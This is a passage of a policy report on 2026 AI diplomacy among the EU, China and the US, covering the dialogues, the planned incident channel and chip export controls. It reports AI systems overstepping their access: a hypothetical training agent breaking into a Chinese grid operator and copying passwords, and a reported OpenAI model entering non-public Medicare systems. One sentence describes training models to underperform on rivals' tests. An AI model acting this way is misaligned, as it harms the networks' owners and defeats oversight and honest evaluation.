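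There is also no evidence yet that the members act together. Pakistan's warning at the Security Council matched China's position, but Pakistan was close to China long before WAICO existed and has its own reasons to want foreign technology. The case for calling WAICO a bloc would be much stronger if its members began to vote as a group on AI at the UN, or to adopt Chinese technical standards instead of international ones.

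For now, WAICO is better described as a development club with a dominant founder, China. SESEC reported that WAICO was still choosing its leadership. Much will depend on who runs and funds the Secretariat. If China provides most of the staff and money, equal votes in the Council will be of limited use to members that disagree with it.

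## The European Union and China

The European Union and China have no regular talks on AI risk. Their High-Level Digital Dialogue, the official forum where they discussed AI in most detail, is not known to have met since September 2023. The EU has not joined China's new AI organisation. But France separately issued a joint declaration on AI with China in 2024.

### When officials have discussed AI

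The EU and China held their first Digital Dialogue in September 2020 and their second three years later, on September 18, 2023, when Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, met Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing in Beijing. The agenda covered AI, online platforms, industrial data and product safety. The Commission explained its planned AI Act and stressed human rights, according to its press release, which Press Club Brussels published. Jourová spoke of "extreme risks" and wanted to engage China in "designing effective governance at the multilateral level", the Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported. In the talks she also raised a UN report on the use of AI to violate human rights in Xinjiang, the western region where the Chinese government keeps the mostly Muslim Uyghurs under heavy surveillance.

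The EU and China only exchanged views on AI, but they signed a plan on unsafe products sold online. Under the plan, the European Commission and China's customs agency would share information quickly and hold regular workshops. The two sides have no known equivalent for dangerous AI models.

Jourová and Zhang also agreed to resume the ICT Dialogue, a lower-level forum on digital technology and regulation that had not met since 2020. Neither side is known to have announced a meeting of the forum since that agreement. There is also no sign of a third Digital Dialogue. In mid-2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the European Commission both still listed the 2023 meeting as the most recent in their overviews of the relationship.

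The EU's leaders discussed AI with Xi at a summit in Beijing in December 2023. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said they would talk about "how to increase our cooperation on global rules for artificial intelligence", according to statements collected in IEU Monitoring's *24th EU-China Summit* (2023). Xi also called for dialogue and cooperation on AI. But the EU's press release mentioned AI only as part of the digital economy, where the EU wanted fair competition and respect for human rights.

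At the next summit, on July 24, 2025, only China still talked about AI in public. Xi said China was ready for "policy communication and practical cooperation" with the EU on AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Meets with President of the European Council António Costa* (2025). The EU's long press release, which its diplomatic service republished as EEAS's *25th EU-China summit* (2025), does not mention AI, although it lists joint achievements since 2023, including work on emissions trading, financial regulation and the chemicals used to make drugs. The leaders may still have discussed AI in private.

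| Channel | Subject | Last known meeting |
|---|---|---|
| High-Level Digital Dialogue | Digital policy, including AI | September 2023 |
| ICT Dialogue | Digital technology and regulation | 2020 |
| EU–China summit | The whole relationship | July 2025 |
| Trade and investment consultations | Trade balance, export controls, intellectual property, reform of the World Trade Organization | October 2026 |

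The trade consultations, which began in June 2026, are the newest channel between the EU and China. *EU and China launch trade consultations* (Torbidoni, 2026) lists the four subjects they began with, and AI is not one of them. China's trade officials discuss AI with the United States but have no known mandate to discuss it with the EU.

### The French–Chinese declaration

Xi and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance on May 6, 2024, during Xi's state visit to France and about a week before the Geneva talks. They recognised that AI brought opportunities and risks, and supported international work on it through the UN. China promised to take part in the AI summit that France was planning for 2025, and invited France to that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai.

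China kept its promise by sending Zhang Guoqing to the Paris summit. Anyone could check that promise, but it required little of China. The two presidents did not agree to test models together or warn each other of accidents, and they did not set up an AI dialogue with scheduled meetings.

The declaration does not bind the EU or the other 26 member states. It shows that China can get a friendlier statement from one European government than from the European Commission, which has to take account of governments more suspicious of China. The French government also had its own reason to seek China's support, because an AI summit without China would have looked much less important.

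### Partner, competitor and systemic rival

Since 2019 the EU has officially described China as a partner, an economic competitor and a "systemic rival", by which it means that the Chinese government promotes a different model of government. This description allows the Commission to work with China on some subjects while opposing it on others.

Climate change fits the formula fairly well. At their 2025 summit, the two sides issued a joint statement on it, which the EU's delegation in Beijing calls the first joint statement from an EU–China summit in the 2020s. The two sides compete fiercely over electric cars and solar panels, but neither can use its own emissions cuts against the other.

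AI involves China in all three of the roles the EU assigns it, as partner, competitor and systemic rival. Stopping criminals from using a model to design a pathogen calls for partnership. European and Chinese companies compete to sell AI, and the Chinese government's use of it to watch its citizens is part of what the EU means by systemic rivalry. Tests of dangerous abilities are also sensitive because they can help attackers. This helps explain why the Commission has discussed regulation, standards and human rights with China but has not publicly proposed joint testing of dangerous abilities.

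Chinese leaders dislike the EU's description of China as a rival. Xi told the EU's leaders in 2023 that the two sides should not see each other as rivals "just because our systems are different", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets European Council President Charles Michel* (2023). *More partner and less rival*, from the European University Institute's EUIdeas, explores cooperation issue by issue instead. For AI, that would mean finding subjects that officials can separate from surveillance and military power.

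### How each side labels AI-generated content

Labelling is one such subject, since China and the EU both want people to know when AI has made an image, video or piece of text.

Under Chinese rules in force since September 2025, AI services must put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead people. They must also add hidden data to the file that identifies it as AI-generated and names the service. Online platforms must check for this data and, if it is missing but they detect other signs of AI, mark the content as suspected AI output.

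The EU's AI Act divides labelling duties differently. Companies that build AI generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. People or organisations that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people, places or events. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties began to apply in August 2026, with extra time for generators already on the market.

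The hidden marks are the best opportunity for a shared standard. If a fake video of a bank's collapse, made with a Chinese app, spread in Europe, platforms there could detect it more easily by reading the Chinese mark. Neither government would have to reveal a secret. Engineers from both sides already meet in international standards bodies. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the committee drafting Europe's AI standards at the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, spoke at a standards forum in Shanghai in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

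The EU and China would find it much harder to agree on what happens after a platform detects the mark. If a user asks for content without a visible label, a Chinese service may provide it but must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Police could use that record to find a fraudster or a dissident. China also requires AI output to uphold "core socialist values", so even a clearly labelled video mocking Xi would be forbidden, whereas the EU lets satirists disclose their use of AI in a way that does not spoil the joke. The two sides could share a file format, but the EU could not safely promise to help China find out who made a file.

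### Disputes over privacy, technology and trade

European regulators have acted against Chinese AI services mainly under privacy law. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had just become popular, to stop processing Italians' data. The company had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal, arguing that the company sent users' data to China without the protection EU law requires.

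The Italian authority had also blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, so its action against DeepSeek does not show special hostility to Chinese companies. The Berlin case is more specific to China because it rests partly on the Chinese authorities' broad powers to obtain data from companies. Neither case stops a European company from downloading DeepSeek's model and running it on its own servers, which can keep the data in Europe.

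Other restrictions do target dependence on foreign suppliers. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a law that could force telecom operators to remove equipment from "high-risk" suppliers, most likely the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, on which European carmakers depended, according to the American think tank CFR (2025). China had already introduced export controls on rare earths and magnets, and at the July summit the EU asked it to lift them.

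The quarrels continued in 2026. Euronews' *EU officials to travel to China* (2026) reported in August that China had barred companies from giving the Commission information for its investigations into foreign subsidies after the trade consultations began. By then, the EU's trade deficit with China had reached a record €1 billion a day.

The talks survived, and the two sides met in Beijing on October 8 and 9. They agreed on 16 points, including an understanding on trade in hybrid cars, according to Global Times' *China, EU reach 16-point consensus on areas including trade, investment, export controls* (2026). They scheduled a video meeting for January and another full round for March 2027. Ng (2026), in *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions*, had written that the two sides were willing to talk because they depended on each other and were uncertain about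 American trade policy.

Disputes alone cannot explain why the Digital Dialogue has lapsed, because the EU and China have kept talking about trade despite retaliation. They have done so because each wants something from the other that it cannot easily get elsewhere, and neither has treated AI risk as being as urgent as trade.

### Advisory meetings and state media

Members of two advisory bodies, the European Economic and Social Committee and the China Economic and Social Council, discussed AI at a roundtable in Hangzhou in September 2026. The European committee represents employers, trade unions and other civil society groups. One of its members, Luka Bogdan, said that if AI got out of control, the consequences would be unforeseeable and very hard to manage, according to *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026), published by the Chinese state website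 China.org.cn. Miao Wei, from China's main political advisory body, wanted police forces to work together against cross-border crimes involving AI.

The Hangzhou meeting was the 21st in its series, so this channel has lasted much better than the Digital Dialogue. But the channel's members can only give advice, and cannot commit the Commission to share information or the Chinese government to restrain a company.

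Chinese state media often publish European calls for partnership, which readers can easily mistake for EU policy. China Daily's *Collaboration seen as key to shaping the future of AI* (2026) quoted Charles Michel on the aims that Europe and China share. Michel used to chair the EU's summits and now teaches at the China Europe International Business School. Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026) is by Jens Eskelund, president of the EU Chamber of Commerce in China. He reasonably warns that two sets of AI standards would raise costs, but the European companies his chamber represents would also benefit from easier access to both markets.

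China Economic Net's *European Experts Look to China for Stronger Cooperation on AI Governance* (2026) reports on a conference in Wuzhen in November. Two of its main experts came from Britain and Switzerland, which are not in the EU. One of them, Max Stauffer of the Swiss think tank Simon Institute, proposed that China and Europe exchange data on incidents such as cyberattacks by groups of AI agents. His proposal was more practical than any in the official summit statements.

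### Engagement or caution

Europeans who favour engagement can point out that Chinese open-weight models are already available in Europe, and that an attacker in a third country can use them against a European hospital. The EU would learn more about such dangers if it had regular contact with the Chinese officials who regulate the developers. Another argument for engagement is European independence. The British computer scientist Wendy Hall said in Wuzhen that Chinese open-weight models gave Europe an alternative to American technology and some protection against American restrictions.

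The same facts also support a case for caution. Replacing dependence on American models with dependence on Chinese ones would leave Europe exposed to a government that has already used rare earths and chips as leverage. European officials who sign friendly texts about "people-centred" AI also risk making Chinese surveillance look respectable. And the EU can use its own law to set safety duties for the most powerful models sold in Europe, without China's consent.

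That last argument is weaker for models whose weights are freely available. A Chinese company can publish a model's weights without an office, staff or paying customers in Europe, so European law is hard to enforce against it. No Chinese developer was among the first companies to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models in August 2025. Exchanging warnings about incidents would help fill this gap, and the EU could arrange this without sharing its tests or softening its position on human rights.

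### The EU's answer on WAICO

According to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026), the Brussels news outlet Rapporteur reported in October 2026 that China had proposed that the Commission join WAICO. Rapporteur also reported that the Commission had told experts from the member states about the proposal that week. On October 23 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the EU had received no formal invitation, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since diplomats often ask informally first. Regnier did not say whether the EU would accept, and the Commission is not known to have announced a decision since.

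The EU has taken a clearer position on an American project, Pax Silica. The Commission signed its declaration on the EU's behalf on June 25. The US-led group aims to secure the supply of chips, materials and infrastructure for AI, according to CADE's *EU joins Pax Silica declaration on AI and chip supply chains*. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the China-led WAICO, so joining one does not automatically rule out joining the other. But by August the American government was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not be in both camps, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

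No EU member state has joined WAICO. The EU would gain little from the training and technology that attract poorer countries to it, and it can discuss AI with China at the UN instead. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, spoke for the EU at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI in July, according to EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

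## The US–China dialogue and incident channel of 2026

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel, a direct line through which their governments would warn each other of serious AI incidents. This was the first attempt at regular official talks since the single meeting in Geneva in 2024. By December 5 neither government appeared to have said who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident. It was also unclear whether the November dialogue had taken place as planned.

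### The Beijing summit in May

The Trump administration showed little interest in AI talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a powerful model. The model alarmed officials in both capitals, and before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May they quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times story *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. A senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI like the ones it had in other fields.

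Officials gave different accounts of what the summit had achieved. Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, reported for China Daily that the two presidents had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Bessent described something narrower, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. He expected talks on it to begin "within the next four to eight weeks", according to Elmgren and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the research institute IAPS. Trump said that he and Xi had also discussed "guardrails".

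Bessent said that both governments worried about such groups getting hold of advanced models, the danger his protocol would have addressed, though neither wanted to stifle innovation, according to the OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026). But officials did not start talking until about eighteen weeks after the visit, and the AI passages that the two governments published in September do not mention a protocol.

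Although Bessent was the official most responsible for cooperating with China on AI, he was meanwhile also one of the most vocal in public about beating it. In June he said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On September 9, less than two weeks before the talks, Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, quoted his warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

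Expectations for the talks were low. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought the two sides were unlikely to solve any major problem but might try to agree on the definitions of basic terms, such as "frontier model". Kimmel noted that few details were available and that a recent opinion article in Chinese state media had accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

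### The talks in New York

The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined He Lifeng and Bessent for the talks in New York on September 20, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times reported that China's commerce ministry counted the session as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Diplomats had already held AI talks in Geneva.

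According to Berkowitz, Bessent focused on creating the incident channel. American officials then announced the plan before the presidents met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The commerce ministry's account that week did not mention a channel.

In 2024, before the administration took an interest in the idea, Lawfare published a proposal for an AI incident hotline, arguing that governments need ways to contain accidents as well as prevent them. In 2026, a senior American official raised the idea with a Chinese vice premier for the first time.

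### Two texts from the Washington summit

Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. As he left, Kelly and colleagues wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late that night, and the Chinese government published its own list of outcomes on Saturday. Kelly and colleagues were still strictly correct, because the presidents had not signed a common text on AI. The table compares the two governments' wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

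| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
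| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two versions are so close that the negotiators must have worked from shared language. Both call the November meeting the "next" exchange, which suggests that both governments counted New York as the first. The American version used "by" November, which would have allowed an earlier meeting, while the Chinese version used "in", which committed both sides to that month. Either way, the two sides had to meet before December, the only deadline in the agreement on AI.

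The same negotiators were much more specific about trade than about the incident channel, for which the presidents set no starting date and assigned no staff. The negotiators agreed to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the White House said a new Board of Trade had begun work that week, ABC News reported.

### "Super intelligence" or "artificial intelligence"

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump dislikes the older term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

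The Chinese government did not adopt the new term. It wrote "AI" throughout its passage on the dialogue, and Xinhua, the state news agency, did the same in *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Xinhua's November account of the Shenzhen meeting used "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's words. A headline on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), put the term in quotation marks. Xi may have agreed only that the Americans could call the technology what they liked, or the White House may have overstated what he said.

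Both names cover the same technology, so this dispute probably matters less than it seems. The larger problem is that neither government has defined an "incident" under either name.

### What officials said before Shenzhen

China's foreign ministry supported the dialogue but did not want it to become the main forum for AI. When a reporter asked on September 28 whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through it "and other channels". He added that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

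On October 23, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that China and the United States should guard against risks and "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This was more ambitious than anything in the September texts, and Trump had rejected this kind of agreement at the UN a month earlier.

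Bessent gave the fullest American account in his speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10. He said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, whose purposes included preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the United States expected to exchange good practices on two subjects that were not in the September texts: testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology.

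China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to 凤凰网, he called for more cooperation on trade, technology and cultural exchange and for careful handling of differences, and only Bessent discussed the AI agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's published summary of the September agreement also omitted Bessent's two subjects. Chinese officials may have agreed to them privately, but the public record contains no joint promise to carry out the testing exchange that the United States expects.

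### The planned exchange on testing

Bessent spoke of "best practices", which suggests that officials would compare methods. For example, an American official might explain how testers check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, without handing over the test questions. Bessent did not propose that either country test the other's models or delay a release because of a bad result.

Both governments have something to exchange because each has a body that examines AI models before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs mandatory security assessments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, has agreements with the main American developers to examine their models, according to Elmgren and Koh. Neither body is known for trade negotiation, so the dialogue would have to include people other than those who met in New York.

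Kyle Chan, a fellow at the American think tank Brookings, thought cooperation might begin with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reported. He warned that distrust could hold back even that. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists questions the governments would have to settle, including who takes part, how to treat open models, whether China gets access to American models and how the talks relate to chip controls. The last two could easily dominate the meeting, as chip controls did in Geneva.

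Knowledge of testing methods can also help a competitor. A company that knows how the other side looks for hacking ability can train its model to do badly on those tests. Officials could reduce this problem by starting with tests of general reliability, but they would learn little about the most serious dangers this way.

### Why the existing lines are not enough

The two governments already have a hotline between their capitals and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. Elmgren and Koh argue that neither suits an AI incident. A call on the defence link requires 48 hours' notice, and the people who answer these lines may not have the technical knowledge to judge what they hear.

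The lines have also failed when relations were bad. According to Elmgren and Koh, China did not answer American calls on the hotline in 1999, after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The defence link went unused during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

An AI incident could require a faster response than those crises did. In September, security experts from both countries, who meet in an unofficial dialogue, warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. The affected government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes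 to prevent nuclear crisis* reported that the experts also proposed putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over major cyberattacks, and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

The usual model for such a line is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. American and Russian staff can still exchange messages about arms control treaties through their centres at any hour. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) values the short, fixed format of these messages. She thinks agreeing on a similar format for AI would force officials to work out technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided.

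### How a warning would travel

A warning would go through five steps. The governments have said something about two of them, mostly through Bessent.

| Step | What officials have said | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Someone discovers the incident | Nothing | Whether companies must tell their government, and how soon |
| A government decides whether to send a warning | The incident must be "serious" | What counts as serious, and who decides |
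| It sends the warning | It should do so quickly and directly | Which agency sends it and which receives it |
| The warning describes the incident | Nothing | Which facts it must contain, and in what form |
| The other government responds | Nothing | Whether it must reply, share what it finds or hold back from retaliating |

The trigger for a warning is the hardest thing to define. If officials set the threshold too low, they will flood each other with reports of minor failures and stop reading them, but if they set it too high, the warning will come after the damage. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* describes one method, from Gomez and co-authors, that applies eight criteria in sequence. The first two are filters, and they include whether AI helped to cause the event. Gomez (2026) also cites an OECD finding that definitions of an AI incident differ considerably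 from one set of regulations to another, so the Chinese and American governments cannot simply borrow an agreed one.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that this channel define an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised, and endangers life or property so badly that it requires "an urgent large-scale response". Slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate, would not count.

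They would also give the channel to civilian agencies, because armed forces tend to break off contact first when relations worsen. The State Department already hosts the nuclear centre, so it could run the American end with technical help from CAISI. China's foreign ministry and cyberspace regulator could run the other end together, or the regulator could lead. This would take the channel away from the Treasury and China's trade officials, who negotiated it. Asia Society attributed the end of the Geneva channel mainly to its staffing, so the choice of agency could decide whether this one lasts.

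Elmgren and Koh propose that the notices be voluntary and contain only technical facts, on a standard form. Governments would not use the channel to accuse each other of attacks or to exchange intelligence. Nobody could enforce such an arrangement, but it would be easier for both sides to accept. Elmgren and Koh recognise that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier channels, and think the best protection is for both governments to feel equally at risk.

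In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that officials from both sides also review what happened once an emergency is over. They model this on the yearly maritime safety talks between the two militaries, which have continued through many disputes. Regular meetings would also let officials get to know each other before they had to handle a crisis, which is perhaps the best argument for linking the channel to the dialogue.

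### If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company

Suppose an American company is training an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to find weaknesses in a practice network. Because of a setup mistake, the agent can reach the internet. It breaks into the office network of a Chinese electricity company and copies passwords for the computers that control part of the grid, but it causes no power cuts.

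The American company's engineers probably find out first, when they see strange traffic and stop the agent. Before they tell anyone, they will want to find out what it did, and the company's lawyers will want to know who might sue. If the company calls the government, an official has to decide whether the incident is serious, given that an American server holds passwords to a foreign power grid but no one has been hurt and nothing has broken.

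If the official decides to warn China, a useful notice would include when the agent got in, which internet addresses it used, which machines it reached, what it copied, whether it was still running, and whom to contact with questions. It would not need to explain how the model works. The Chinese agency would pass the notice to the electricity company, which could change its passwords and look for anything the agent had left behind. Someone would also have to tell the Chinese military, so that its commanders did not mistake the intrusion for preparation for war.

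Without a warning, the Chinese defenders would see only that someone using American IP addresses had broken into the grid and stolen passwords. If this happened during a crisis over Taiwan, they would have good reason to suspect American intelligence.

A warning might not remove the suspicion, however, because an American spy agency that feared discovery could send the same message and blame a training accident. Chinese officials would want evidence, such as the company's records of what the agent did, which they could compare with traces on their own machines. So Elmgren and Koh's rule that the channel should not deal with attribution may be hard to keep. The receiving government will first want to know whether someone did this on purpose, and calling the incident an accident already answers that question.

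A similar incident has occurred between allies, the United States and Australia. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

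The Australian case shows two weaknesses in the plans for a channel. It would probably not have qualified for a warning under Elmgren and Koh's definition, because it endangered nobody and required no large-scale response, but a government that found a foreign AI system in its health service would certainly want to know why. A notice that arrived three months late would also have been useless in a crisis, even if the capitals had a good line between them.

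Open-weight models create another gap. In Bessent's description, each government would warn the other about serious incidents with its own models. But if a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government may not know. The channel could still help if American officials could also use it to ask questions. The Chinese developer might be able to explain how its model behaves, even though it could not switch off the gang's copy.

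### Whether the channel needs new rules for companies

Al-Sayed considers the nuclear model "pointless" for AI unless governments also regulate the companies. The United States and the Soviet Union reported on their own missiles, which they controlled and understood. But private companies develop the most advanced AI, and the American government mostly encourages them to share their models voluntarily. Several recent break-ins became public only because the companies reported them. She also worries that a channel between governments could shift attention away from any developer that caused an accident.

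Elmgren and Koh agree that reporting inside both countries is poor and could itself cause confusion. But they would set up the channel now and improve domestic reporting at the same time, because the channel costs little and would take time to negotiate.

They have the better argument about timing. A line without reporting rules behind it would still be useful whenever the victim noticed the intrusion first and wanted to ask about it. But Al-Sayed is right about the warnings. In the example of the power company, the longest delay could easily come before any official in Washington heard of the problem, and an agreement with China would not shorten it.

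Trump's own position could limit his officials' diplomacy here. In May he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed guardrails. On the day he received Xi in September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI as it was. The Straits Times reported that he said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump's refusal is consistent with the agreement as his officials wrote it. Neither a telephone line nor a conversation about testing slows down any developer, which is probably why he could accept both while opposing almost every other restraint. A conflict would arise later if officials found that the channel worked only when companies had to report accidents within hours, or if the talks on testing led to a common minimum standard. Bessent would then need a rule that the president has said he does not want.

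The Chinese government could more easily require its companies to report incidents, since it already regulates them more closely. But it may be reluctant to warn the United States, because that would mean telling a rival about a failure that Chinese officials might prefer to keep from their own public. The September agreement does not require them to send a warning. American officials would also be tempted to stay silent if the incident involved a secret military project.

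### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The meeting went ahead even though the United States had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier. According to Bessent, the presidents agreed that people should take part in military decisions that use AI.

It is unclear whether this was the exchange that the two governments had promised for November. EconoTimes reported that two days before the meeting they had not announced a date for one. The governments could count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue and Prokerala had taken the September text to refer to the Shenzhen meeting. But the presidents also had trade to discuss, and they are unlikely to have compared testing methods or drafted a form for warnings. Neither government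 appears to have said that specialists met separately, and AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions no session of the dialogue.

Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is open, although they could have opened it quietly. On November 17, EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel, what they would report or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries had no shared criteria for giving notice and no common idea of how to respond. One of them could therefore still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

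Bessent's messages were as mixed after his trip to Shenzhen as before it. He called the understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. He also said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that America's best defence against them was for its companies to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne. The channel was supposed to be used partly to share warnings about such attacks.

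### What is planned for Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In his November speech, Bessent said that the presidents' relationship now defined relations between the two countries, whose leaders had never met so often in one year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Frequent summits give officials deadlines, but they also make the AI talks depend on the two presidents, and Trump must leave office in January 2029.

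In September, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make the new stability more institutional, ABC News reported. For AI, that would require named offices that keep working between summits, and the governments have not yet identified any.

Neither government appears to have published plans to discuss AI in Miami. The presidents have urgent trade business there, including the tariff cuts they agreed in September and the future of their tariff truce, which they had extended by only two months. AsiaOne reported that no announcement on either came out of Shenzhen. For now, the officials who would have to finish the incident channel also have to settle the tariffs.

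## Export controls during the talks

The United States tightened its chip controls on November 16, 2026, and Trump still met Xi in Shenzhen three days later. Since 2022, China has protested against American controls and sometimes responded with its own, but it is not known to have cancelled talks on AI risk because of them.

### Why chips matter

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, which takes an enormous number of multiplications. AI chips do many multiplications at once. To train a frontier model, a company needs tens of thousands of these chips linked together for weeks or months, and it needs more to answer users afterwards. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been.

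The American company Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and since 2023 it has also restricted sales of some older ones. An EU country therefore takes part in the controls, although each member state decides on its own export licences.

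American officials justify the controls mainly by citing the danger of misuse. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, warns in its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that China and other rivals could use computing power to develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on networks and spread disinformation. So the American government gives similar dangers as reasons both to talk to China and to deny it chips.

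### How the controls work

The bureau scores each chip by its "total processing performance", which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Exporters need a licence to send China any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more, and some lower-scoring ones that have high performance for their area. The United States also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC has to follow the same rules.

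Under a "presumption of denial", US officials refuse export licence applications unless the applicant has an exceptional case, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its merits. The United States also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, including Z.ai, that need a licence to receive American technology.

Until November 2026 the controls applied mainly to the chips themselves. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent time on one in Malaysia, because no chip had to enter China. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that renting gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The House has passed Lawler's bill to close this gap.

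### Changes since October 2022

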